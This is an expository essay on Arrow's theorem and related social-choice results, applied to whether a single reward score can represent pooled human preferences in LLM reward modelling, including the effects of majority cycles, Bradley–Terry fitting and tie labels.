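Frederic Schick proposed escaping Arrow's theorem by no longer requiring ties to be transitive. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (written in 1969–70 and published in 2014), Gibbard replied that the rules this allows are about as unattractive as dictatorship. Any quasi-transitive rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship is what Gibbard calls a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision. The oligarchs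 are a fixed set of voters who get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can stop the electorate from strictly preferring an alternative that he or she ranks lower. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, while the unanimity-or-tie rule makes every voter an oligarch.

The reason lies in how winning coalitions overlap. Suppose coalition S can make the group prefer A to B, and coalition T can make it prefer B to C, even if everyone else objects. Give the voters these rankings:

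| Voters | Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both S and T | A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |
| In S only | C, A, B | yes | no | no |
| In T only | B, C, A | no | yes | no |
| In neither | C, B, A | no | no | no |

The group prefers A to B and B to C, so quasi-transitivity requires it to prefer A to C. Only the voters in both coalitions share that preference, so their overlap must be a winning coalition. A similar argument shows that the same coalitions win on every pair. Repeatedly taking overlaps leaves a core of voters who belong to every winning coalition and can win without anyone else. These voters are the oligarchs, and each has a veto because no coalition can win without every one of them.

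This is why a rule can't avoid the theorem by ignoring a few objectors. If any 99 of 100 annotators could decide a comparison, then 98 would have to be enough as well, because two coalitions of 99 may have only 98 members in common. Two coalitions of 98 may share only 96, and so on, until two coalitions with no members in common could decide the same comparison in opposite ways. If the rule treats all annotators alike, it can avoid this only by requiring unanimity.

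According to *Computability of simple games* (2007), the group's strict preferences are transitive if enlarging a winning coalition always gives another winning coalition, and so does taking the overlap of two. If one of any two opposing camps also always wins, the group relation is a full weak order. With finitely many voters, the core then contains only one person, as in Arrow's theorem. The oligarchies exist because neither camp has to win when ties are allowed.

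Gibbard thought a small oligarchy was undemocratic and a large one was useless. Duddy and Piggins quote him as writing that when everyone has a veto, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". In their own example, two of three people prefer x to y and two prefer y to z, but one person objects in each case, so the group declares both pairs tied.

The group could also decline to compare alternatives on which its members disagree. In the two-annotator example, it would then rank C above B and leave the other pairs open. This relation is transitive and contains no cycle, because the missing comparisons break the chain. Livson and Prokopenko's theorem requires every pair to be compared, so it doesn't cover such a rule. But John Weymark proved in 1984 that transitive rules with such gaps are also oligarchies, so the vetoes remain.

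*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) identifies negative transitivity as the part of Arrow's requirement that matters here. The group's strict preferences are negatively transitive if, whenever x is not above y and y is not above z, x is not above z. If they are, there must be a dictator, even if the group may leave pairs uncompared. The example violates this condition under either description, because C is not above A and A is not above B, yet C is above B.

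Duddy and Piggins suggest letting group preference come in degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which the group prefers x to y is roughly the proportion of people who do, or the pooled share in reward modelling terms. One objector can keep this figure below 1 but can't bring it down to 0, so everyone has only a weak veto, which Duddy and Piggins find much less objectionable. Whether the rule is quasi-transitive depends on how one extends that notion to degrees.

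### If only strict cycles are forbidden

Acyclicity is a still weaker requirement that forbids only strict cycles. An acyclic group relation may put A above B and B above C while leaving A and C tied. Some rules that meet this requirement can override a lone objector, but when there are enough alternatives, individual voters again have vetoes.

Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb. It concerns rules that satisfy IIA, never produce a strict cycle, treat all alternatives alike, and never rank an alternative lower because it has gained support. Under such a rule, however the voters are divided into blocs, at least one bloc has a veto as long as there are no more blocs than alternatives. A bloc has a veto if the group can't prefer y to x when every member of the bloc prefers x to y.

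The proof is a larger version of Condorcet's example. With five blocs and five alternatives, the rankings are:

| Bloc | Ranking | The one preference it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | E over A |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A | A over B |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B | B over C |
| 4 | D, E, A, B, C | C over D |
| 5 | E, A, B, C, D | D over E |

Each preference in the right-hand column has the support of the other four blocs. If no bloc had a veto, the group would adopt all five preferences, which form a strict cycle.

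A bloc can be a single person. Whenever there are at least as many alternatives as voters, at least one voter has a veto, as happens with five annotators and five responses. Later work by Douglas Blair, Robert Pollak and David Kelsey replaced the requirement of equal treatment for alternatives with weaker assumptions and found similar vetoes.

In larger groups, supermajority rules can avoid strict cycles without giving any individual a veto. With k alternatives, the group prefers x to y only if more than (k − 1)/k of the voters who are not indifferent between them prefer x. For three alternatives, the support must exceed two thirds. Condorcet's majorities are exactly two thirds, so the rule treats them as ties. For ten alternatives, the support must exceed 90 per cent, so a 90 to 10 split among 100 annotators would count as a tie. Lowering the threshold far enough to produce more strict preferences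 brings strict cycles back. Holliday and Kelley consider the rule impractical in many settings with more than a few alternatives, and conclude that a workable voting method has to relax IIA.

### What a dictator's ties leave open

When nobody can be indifferent, a dictatorship must copy the dictator's whole ranking. When ties are allowed, Arrow's definition requires the group to follow only the dictator's strict preferences. If the dictator is indifferent between two alternatives, other voters or a fixed convention may determine how the group ranks them.

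When ties are allowed, a dictatorial rule can produce a cycle. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2009) gives an example with two voters. The group follows voter 1's strict preferences and declares a tie between two alternatives if both voters are indifferent between them. If only voter 1 is indifferent, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whatever voter 2's strict preference. This rule satisfies unanimity and IIA, but it produces a strict cycle when voter 1 is indifferent among all three alternatives and voter 2 has a strict order.

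When ties are allowed, the lack of a dictator guarantees a cycle, but a rule with a dictator can also produce one. Without ties, a rule can produce a cycle if and only if it has no dictator.

Mossel and Tamuz also work out exactly which rules satisfy unanimity, IIA and transitivity. Each has a dictator and a second rule for the pairs on which the dictator is indifferent. This second rule may put the alternatives into fixed tiers. If a tier has only two alternatives, any method can decide between them. A tier of three or more must either always be tied or have its own dictator, whose ranking the group always follows or always reverses. A further rule of the same type then handles the pairs on which that dictator is indifferent.

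They compare the result to a company's chain of command. The chief executive ranks four options. If she is indifferent between x and y, another executive decides, and if he is indifferent too, x ranks above y. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. But she couldn't let a different person decide each of the three pairs formed by x, y and z, because their answers might form a cycle.

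There are surprisingly many such rules. For three alternatives, Mossel and Tamuz's formulas give 366 rules with two voters and 356,475 with three, compared with 2 and 3 when ties are impossible. All of them still have a dictator, as Arrow's theorem requires.

The 2026 topological restatement by Livson and colleagues has the same asymmetry. They associate a surface with each rule's results on three alternatives, and restate Arrow's theorem in terms of whether that surface is orientable or, like a Möbius strip, non-orientable. The restatement holds with or without ties. When ties are allowed, however, a non-orientable surface is no longer proof that a rule satisfying unanimity and IIA has no dictator, because a dictator's indifference can also give rise to a cycle.

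## When one reward score can represent pooled preferences

A reward score can represent pooled preferences in an ordinal or a cardinal sense. In the ordinal sense, the response that most annotators prefer in each pair must get the higher score, by any margin. In the cardinal sense, the gaps between scores must also reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each response, through the Bradley–Terry formula. Neither is possible if the majority preferences contain a strict cycle. Without such a cycle, a score with the right order always exists, but there may be no score that reproduces the shares.

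### Getting the order right

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the ordinal standard in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They say a reward model captures a set of preferences if r(A) is greater than r(B) whenever the pooled share for A over B exceeds one half. They chose the weakest requirement they could so that any failure would apply to every kind of reward model, not only Bradley–Terry models.

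Their Theorem 2.1 covers any finite set of three or more responses with no ties, meaning no pooled share is exactly one half. A score that captures the preferences exists if and only if the majority relation contains no strict cycle.

As in Condorcet's example, a cycle of any length rules out a score, because scores can't fall at every step and still return to where they started.

For the converse, Liu and colleagues first arrange the responses in a line so that each one beats the next, which is possible even if there are cycles. One starts with any response and inserts the others one at a time, placing each new response directly in front of the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. The new response doesn't beat the one just ahead of it, so that one must beat the new response, because there are no ties.

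If there is no cycle, each response in the line beats every later one, not only the next. If a later response Y beat an earlier response X, following the line from X to Y and then returning to X would form a cycle. Any scores that decrease along the line therefore agree with every majority. In Condorcet's profile, the line A, B, C has A beating B and B beating C, but C also beats A, which completes a cycle.

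Checking every set of three responses is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more steps, and call its first two responses X and Y and its last one Z, so that X beats Y and Z beats X. If Z beats Y, leaving out X gives a shorter cycle. If Y beats Z, then X, Y and Z form a cycle of three, which is also shorter. Ten responses have 120 sets of three to check. It is quicker to count how many others each response beats. If there are no ties, there is no cycle exactly when all the counts are different.

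The theorem guarantees that a suitable score exists, but training may not find it. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51 per cent of the labels, and B beats C with 99 per cent. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C would match these majorities. But if each pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because B has the most wins in total.

The ordinal standard also leaves out the size of the gaps between scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same majorities as scores of 100, 2 and 1, but training a chatbot on each set would produce different results.

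### One data set and no aggregation rule

Theorem 2.1 starts from a single table of pooled shares and uses none of Arrow's conditions. Unrestricted domain, IIA and non-dictatorship all concern how a rule behaves across different profiles, but the theorem involves only one set of preferences.

The shares don't have to come from consistent rankings. If every annotator has a strict order, each can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three shares add up to at most 2. Shares of 0.9 on all three steps add up to 2.7, so some annotators must contradict themselves. Arrow's theorem excludes such annotators, but Theorem 2.1 still applies, so no score can capture their pooled preferences.

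Unlike Arrow's theorem, which starts from a rule for pooling preferences, Theorem 2.1 starts from the data. The results overlap for majority rule, where Arrow's theorem implies a cycle on some profile and Theorem 2.1 implies that no reward score can represent the majorities in that profile. But Condorcet's example is already such a profile, so Arrow's theorem isn't needed to show that reward scores can fail in this way.

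Liu and colleagues distinguish their result from Arrow's, but they also remark that social welfare theory had already established that no reward model exists. This is too strong, because Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that any particular set of preferences lacks a score. Their summary of the theorem also needs to exclude inverse dictators. They state that no rule can satisfy non-imposition (no group preference is fixed in advance), non-dictatorship and IIA together, but a rule that always reverses voter 1's strict order satisfies all three.

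### When some pairs are tied

Liu and colleagues defend the no-tie assumption by pointing out that an odd number of annotators can't split evenly, and that a more precise comparison can resolve any tie. The assumption matters more for the shortcut of checking triples than for the theorem.

Suppose four annotators rank four responses, and each ranking moves the first response of the previous one to the end:

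| Pair | ABCD | BCDA | CDAB | DABC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A | A wins, 3 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B | B wins, 3 to 1 |
| C against D | C | C | C | D | C wins, 3 to 1 |
| D against A | A | D | D | D | D wins, 3 to 1 |
| A against C | A | C | C | A | tie |
| B against D | B | B | D | D | tie |

The first four rows form a strict cycle, so no score can represent these majorities. But no three responses form a strict cycle, because every set of three includes one of the tied pairs. Someone who checked only sets of three for strict cycles would wrongly conclude that a suitable score exists.

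With four annotators, a strict cycle of three is impossible. Each step would need at least three votes, or nine in all, but each annotator can contribute at most two, for a total of eight. Liu and colleagues prove this in an appendix, where they also use the four rotated rankings to construct a cycle. They state their proposition that every cycle implies a cycle of three without the no-tie assumption, but their proof relies on that assumption when it takes one of Y and Z to beat the other.

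The theorem still holds when responses tie, provided that one checks for strict cycles of every length. If there are none, at least one response is unbeaten. If every response were beaten by another, one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses this path would eventually return to an earlier one, forming a cycle. To construct the scores, one gives an unbeaten response the highest score, removes it, and repeats the step with the rest. Tied responses can be ranked in any order, because the definition puts no constraint on their scores.

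However, breaking a tie can create a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A and C are tied. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 match both majorities. These scores still work if a further label breaks the tie in favour of A, but if it favours C, the majorities form a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

A stricter standard also requires tied responses to have equal scores. In this example r(A) would have to both equal and exceed r(C), so a cycle that mixes ties and strict preferences also rules out a single reward score. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) attributes the general result to Kotaro Suzumura, who proved in 1976 that a complete ranking can preserve all the ties and strict preferences in a relation exactly when no cycle contains a strict step. Livson and Prokopenko's definition of a preference cycle therefore fits the stricter standard, while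 Liu and colleagues' definition fits the looser one.

### Reproducing the pooled shares

The cardinal standard is much harder to meet. If p is the pooled share for A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces it only if

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the share, which we can write as L(A, B). The differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The three log-odds must therefore do the same. Their total is the cycle sum:

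cycle sum = L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A)

For Condorcet's profile, each share is two thirds, so each log-odds is ln 2 and the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1955 derived the model from the requirement that odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C, they must be 9 to 4 for A over C. An equivalent condition, the product rule, says that if a separate, randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs, their answers must be as likely to form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A as the reverse cycle. If two thirds of annotators hold each preference in the first cycle, the probabilities are 8/27 and 1/27, so the rule fails. The cycle sum is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities.

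If annotators have compared every pair and every cycle sum is zero, we can construct suitable scores by picking any response R, setting its score to zero, and giving every other response X the score L(X, R). The gap between the scores of any two responses X and Y is then L(X, R) − L(Y, R), which equals L(X, R) + L(R, Y). Since the cycle sum for X, R and Y is zero, this equals L(X, Y), as required.

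A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pooled shares but only n − 1 independent score gaps. For ten responses, that is 45 shares and 9 gaps, so the shares must satisfy 36 separate equations. Sampling error means that real labels will almost never satisfy them all exactly, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds for the population. A small non-zero cycle sum in a data set is therefore weak evidence against the model.

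A single reward score can also fail systematically without any majority cycle, if most of the group is split between opposite rankings. Suppose 11 of 20 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, seven rank them C, B, A, one ranks them B, C, A and one ranks them C, A, B. The shares are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C, so the majority relation is a strict order with A first and C last. But for one score to match the first two shares, the odds for A over C would have to be 9 to 4, a share of 0.69, and the cycle sum is 0.61 rather than zero.

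Replacing the logistic function with another curve would not help here. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes three levels of consistency for shares. Suppose the shares for A over B and for B over C are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the share for A over C to be at least one half, moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of the other two shares, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. Any model in which the share rises with the score gap has the strong form, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. If the first two shares are 0.6 and the share for A over C is 0.55, even the moderate form fails.

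| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | Can scores give the right order? | Can any rising curve fit? | Can Bradley–Terry fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.08 | no | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | yes | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

Liu and colleagues leave open what happens if the share must depend only on the difference between two scores. The table shows how much this requirement narrows the possibilities for three responses.

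### How far off the best scores are

A score that can't reproduce the shares exactly may still come close. In the second row of the table, the best Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of labels has a gap of 0.20 between A and B, 0.20 between B and C, and 0.40 between A and C. It predicts shares of about 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60, where the real ones are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. The order is right, and each share is off by five percentage points. A model that predicted each share exactly would still have an average loss of 0.68, and this fit adds only about 0.005. For Condorcet's cycle, where the best scores are all equal, the extra loss is 0.057.

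One can also use least squares to split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a part that they can't, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) do for any number of items in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. With three responses and equal weights, this means subtracting a third of the cycle sum from each log-odds. In the 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 example, the remaining score gaps are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, the same as the Bradley–Terry fit to two decimal places. Okahara and colleagues warn that the two methods don't generally give the same result for win-or-lose data. In Condorcet's example, each log-odds is exactly a third of the cycle sum, so every score gap is zero.

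Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge how far to trust the resulting ranking. A large remainder means the data have no good overall ranking. They also distinguish inconsistencies within triples from those that appear only around longer loops, which matters when some comparisons are missing. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. If the first response in each pair gets two thirds of the labels, the log-odds around the loop sum to 4 ln 2 rather than zero, but there is no complete triple in which to detect this. Zero sums around all triples therefore rule out inconsistency only if the missing pairs leave no such loops.

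### Splitting the excess loss

Neural reward models complicate this analysis because they can't set each response's score independently. They convert a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how the embedding affects the fit.

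In their model, each annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own scores, and the pooled share is the average over annotators. The pooled shares need not follow the formula. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The pooled shares for A over B and for B over C are both 0.62. Under the formula, the share for A over C would then be 0.72, but it is actually 0.69.

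Dong and colleagues define the excess loss as the average training loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled share. They prove that it splits exactly into two terms:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The split uses an intermediate set of shares, found by averaging the pooled shares over all pairs with the same embeddings. The embedding loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the pooled shares from these averaged shares, and the agreement cost is the average divergence of the averaged shares from the reward model's predictions. The two add up exactly to the average divergence of the pooled shares from the predictions, because the model must make the same prediction for all pairs with the same embeddings, so only their average share affects how well that prediction fits.

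Their first example is Condorcet's cycle with shares of two thirds. If the embedding gives A and C the same value, the averaged share of "A or C" against B is one half, because A beats B by the same margin as B beats C. Equal scores reproduce this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the loss is embedding loss. If the embedding instead separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the scores must now fit the full cycle, so all the loss is agreement cost.

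The total loss is about 0.038 in both cases, so the richer embedding has only moved loss from one term to the other. The total is lower than 0.057 because Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so a third of the pairs contain the same response twice and add no loss.

### A lower bound from cycle sums

Dong and colleagues then show that non-zero cycle sums force the agreement cost above zero. For any three responses, the model's score differences cancel, so the errors in the three log-odds must add up to the cycle sum C. The sum of the squared errors is then at least C²/3. Each squared error adds to the loss in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the averaged share for that pair. Putting these steps together and averaging over random triples gives

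agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of (κ × C²)

where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. They describe this weight as reducing the influence of cycles with a nearly even pair. It does the opposite, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so cycles with a lopsided pair count for less.

For Condorcet's cycle the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true agreement cost. A second version of the bound replaces the cycle sums with the frequency of cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by some margin δ. This version is easier to interpret, but it misses cases such as 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, which have a positive agreement cost but no cycle.

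The bound is also limited to scores whose predicted share for each pair is no more lopsided than the averaged share. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild because any reward model that matches the averaged shares meets it, but such a model loses no agreement anyway. The best fit to averaged shares of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55 violates the condition because it predicts 0.60 for A over C, where the share is 0.55. This fit still satisfies the inequality, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

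Dong and colleagues conclude that the best embedding may be of intermediate size, because a richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost. The two terms can move in opposite directions, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a reward model that fits known shares as well as it can. If a new embedding only makes finer distinctions than the old one, the model can always keep its old scores, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. It could rise if the scores had to meet the condition on lopsided predictions, which changes with the embedding, but ordinary training doesn't impose that condition.

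### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested their account on one synthetic and three real data sets. The synthetic data have a single prompt and several types of annotator, whose scores combine a shared ranking, a component designed to produce cycles, and random noise. Each response's embedding is a string of binary digits, which the researchers make richer by revealing more digits. They fit one Bradley–Terry score to each group of responses with the same embedding.

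The real data come from three datasets. In Jester, people rate jokes on a continuous scale; in Sushi, they rank types of sushi; and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations. Dong and colleagues converted the joke ratings and sushi rankings into pairwise preferences, and used existing sentence encoders to embed the jokes, sushi names and chatbot answers.

In all four data sets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became richer. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, though for MT-Bench the paper claims only that this may be the case.

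The rise in agreement cost is expected from the split. The rise in the total needs another explanation, at least for the synthetic data, where each embedding refines the previous one. It may reflect sampling noise or a fitting procedure that stopped before reaching the best scores. A repeat of the analysis used direct preference optimization, but it held the chatbot fixed and calculated the rewards from the chatbot's probabilities, so the rewards were never adjusted to fit the preferences.

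The real-data results also don't show how common majority cycles are. A rising agreement cost could come from cycles or from acyclic shares that violate the Bradley–Terry formula, and Dong and colleagues report the two loss terms for the real data but not the number of cycles. They show that the region where cycles occur grows with the embedding only for the synthetic data, which they built to contain cycles. Liu and colleagues address frequency with theorems about randomly generated rankings.

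In a final synthetic experiment, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting the reward model and shifting the mix of responses towards high-scoring ones. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds. They prove that this process can settle only when all the responses still in the mix have the same score. Developers normally include a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, but their update has none.

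Jester and Sushi are closer to elections than to reward-model training. They have a fixed list of items and no prompts, and each person can judge many items, which lets researchers estimate the pooled share for many pairs. MT-Bench is a better match because people compare chatbots' answers to the same prompt, but it is meant for evaluating chatbots. In all three cases, the sentence encoder stays fixed and each group of responses gets its own free score. Developers usually train the whole network, which then has to score responses to prompts it has never seen.

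Many preference data sets also have only two responses to each prompt, as in the example of the student's late assignment. Two responses can't form a cycle, and the right gap between their scores can reproduce any preference share between 0 and 1. Labels on only two answers to the student's question can't reveal a cycle that annotators would produce over three.

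## Tied and near-tied labels in preference data

If annotators may declare ties, pooled preferences can contain a cycle with ties, which breaks the transitivity that Arrow requires if a tie means that two responses are equally good. In preference data a tie often means something else, and even a good reward score can then produce such a cycle.

### What a tie label can mean

Suppose a chatbot drafts two emails about a student's late assignment, and an annotator calls them tied. The annotator may find them equally good, or one may be better by too little to notice. The annotator may also not know which is better, perhaps because one draft cites a university rule that they can't check. Or one draft may be warmer and the other clearer, with no obvious way to weigh warmth against clarity.

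A tie label fits a weak order, in which ties are transitive, only if it means that the two drafts are exactly equal. This is also the only reading on which any improvement to one draft, even a corrected comma, must break the tie. An annotator who missed a small difference, doesn't know the comma rule or can't weigh warmth against clarity will probably still call it a tie after the correction.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has no tie labels. They chose pairs of responses that ten reward models scored nearly equally on average. In one pair, both responses ask a user who wants help with a running routine what kind they want, and the two look nearly equal. In another, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, the responses look more like two different kinds of answer, since one lists interpretations and the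 other is a paragraph about poverty and homelessness.

Asking about one quality at a time removes some of the ambiguity. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose "A wins", "Ties" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, so a video could win on one quality and lose on another. To train a video generator later, the researchers mostly averaged the three scores with equal weights, which settles the trade-off between qualities by convention.

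In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) let a language model name the features on which two items differ. Their statistical model records a winner for each feature the language model names, and treats an unmentioned feature as a sign that the difference was too small to mention.

### How developers collect ties

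Anthropic's eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters cannot record a tie. Arena allows ties, and they make up 29.4 per cent of the labels in a public data set of its conversations, according to Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*. They also found identical scores in 17.0 per cent of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers for quality. In a popular version of that data set, every pair has a labelled winner, although 12.1 per cent of the pairs have equal scores. In one such pair, two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5.

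The frequency of ties depends heavily on who labels the pairs and how the question is asked. Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, or about 0.5 and 2.2 per cent.

Developers often discard near-ties before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Llama 3, who kept pairs in which the chosen response was "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. Qwen2's developers paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) use a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss on each label by the strength of the preference, so a preference of strength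 zero has no effect.

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) have annotators mark one video at a time as pass or fail, for example on whether it obeys the laws of physics, instead of comparing videos. The researchers then count a pass against a fail as a win, and two passes as a tie. They don't treat two fails as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. The same objection applies to two passes, which may meet the standard by different margins.

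### A good score can produce a cycle with ties

Suppose an annotator's underlying scores for responses A, B and C are 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the annotator notices only differences of at least 1. They call A and B tied, and B and C tied, but prefer A to C. These labels form a cycle with ties, because A and C would also be tied if ties were transitive. A fixed score for each response and a single threshold still explain all three labels.

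A reward can therefore exist despite such a cycle. The right test for ties of this kind is the looser one, which constrains only strict preferences. No score passes the stricter test, which also requires tied responses to have equal scores. The mathematician Duncan Luce studied relations of this type in 1956 and called them semiorders. They can't contain a cycle of strict preferences, because every strict preference means a drop of at least 1 in the score.

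A threshold doesn't explain every pattern of ties. Suppose an annotator prefers a polished warm draft to a rough warm one, and a polished clear draft to a rough clear one, with each score gap at least as large as the threshold. But they tie each polished draft with the rough draft of the other kind. The gaps in the two preferred pairs add up to at least twice the threshold. The gaps in the two tied pairs have the same total, since they involve the same four scores, so at least one of them must also reach the threshold. No single threshold fits these labels, and the better explanation is that the annotator can't weigh warmth against clarity.

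Thresholds cause more trouble once we pool labels. Here are five annotators, all with the same threshold of 1:

| Annotator | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | A over B, other pairs tied |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | B over C, other pairs tied |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | C over A, other pairs tied |
| 4 and 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | all pairs tied |

Three of the five annotators score A above B, three score B above C and four score A above C, so the majority relation has no cycle. But if a developer drops the ties, only one label remains for each pair, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a pooled share of 100 per cent. If every annotator had a strict order and labelled every pair without ties, shares adding up to 3 would prove that somebody was inconsistent, but here nobody is. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives shares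 of 60 per cent and the same strict cycle.

### Two models that include ties

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Both depend only on the gap between the scores, d = r(A) − r(B), and one extra parameter. C. R. Rao is not the Rao here: P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν e^(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + ν e^d)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

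The model assumes that the annotator perceives the gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, ln ν. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold:

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + κ)

P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + κ)

P(tie) = κ / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + κ)

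Davidson assumed that allowing ties leaves the odds between the two possible winners unchanged at e^d, and that the chance of a tie is κ times the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. When κ is zero, this model also becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues write κ as 2ν, whereas Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues write it as ν in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), so values of ν from the two papers are not directly comparable.

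The models predict different results when a developer ignores ties. Suppose the true gap is 1, and we set both parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time (ν = 3 and κ = 2). The last two columns show the gap a Bradley–Terry fit would give.

| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties are half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 10.9% | 41.5% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
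| Davidson | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties still gives the correct gap when there are enough labels, but it discards some evidence, because ties are more common when the gap is small. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties exaggerates the gap, because a mistaken preference for B has to overcome the threshold as well as the gap. Counting each tie as half a win for each response shrinks the estimated gap under both models.

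A single tie parameter may be too crude for either model. Ameli and colleagues fitted both to Arena votes and found errors above 10 per cent on tie outcomes. When they let the parameter vary with each pair of chatbots, the error fell about a hundredfold. They were ranking chatbots, but reward models that use one tie parameter for every prompt could have the same problem.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

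Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B. Three choose A, one chooses B and 96 declare a tie. Dropping the ties gives A a share of 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. Counting each tie as half a win for A and half for B gives A 3 + 48 out of 100, or 51 per cent. The last column of the table shows the ratio of A's probability to B's after reinforcement learning with β at 0.1, if the two started out equally likely.

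| Treatment | Score gap | A's likelihood relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.10 | 59,000 |
| Count ties as half-wins | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Davidson, κ fitted to these labels | 1.10 | 59,000 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν fitted to these labels | 0.56 | 270 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν fixed at 5 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

The right treatment depends on what the 96 annotators meant. If they found the responses equally good, a gap of 1.10 is badly misleading. If they had no idea which was better, the other four labels are the only evidence, and they are weak evidence, because four tosses of a fair coin split 3 to 1 or more unevenly in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes.

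The treatment of ties also determines whether there is a cycle. Suppose the labels for B against C and for C against A split the same way, 3 to 1 with 96 ties. If we drop the ties, the majorities form a strict cycle with a cycle sum of 3.30. If we count each tie as half a win for each response, the cycle is still strict, but the sum is only 0.12. If a response needs the support of more than half of all annotators to win, every pair is tied and the result is a valid weak order.

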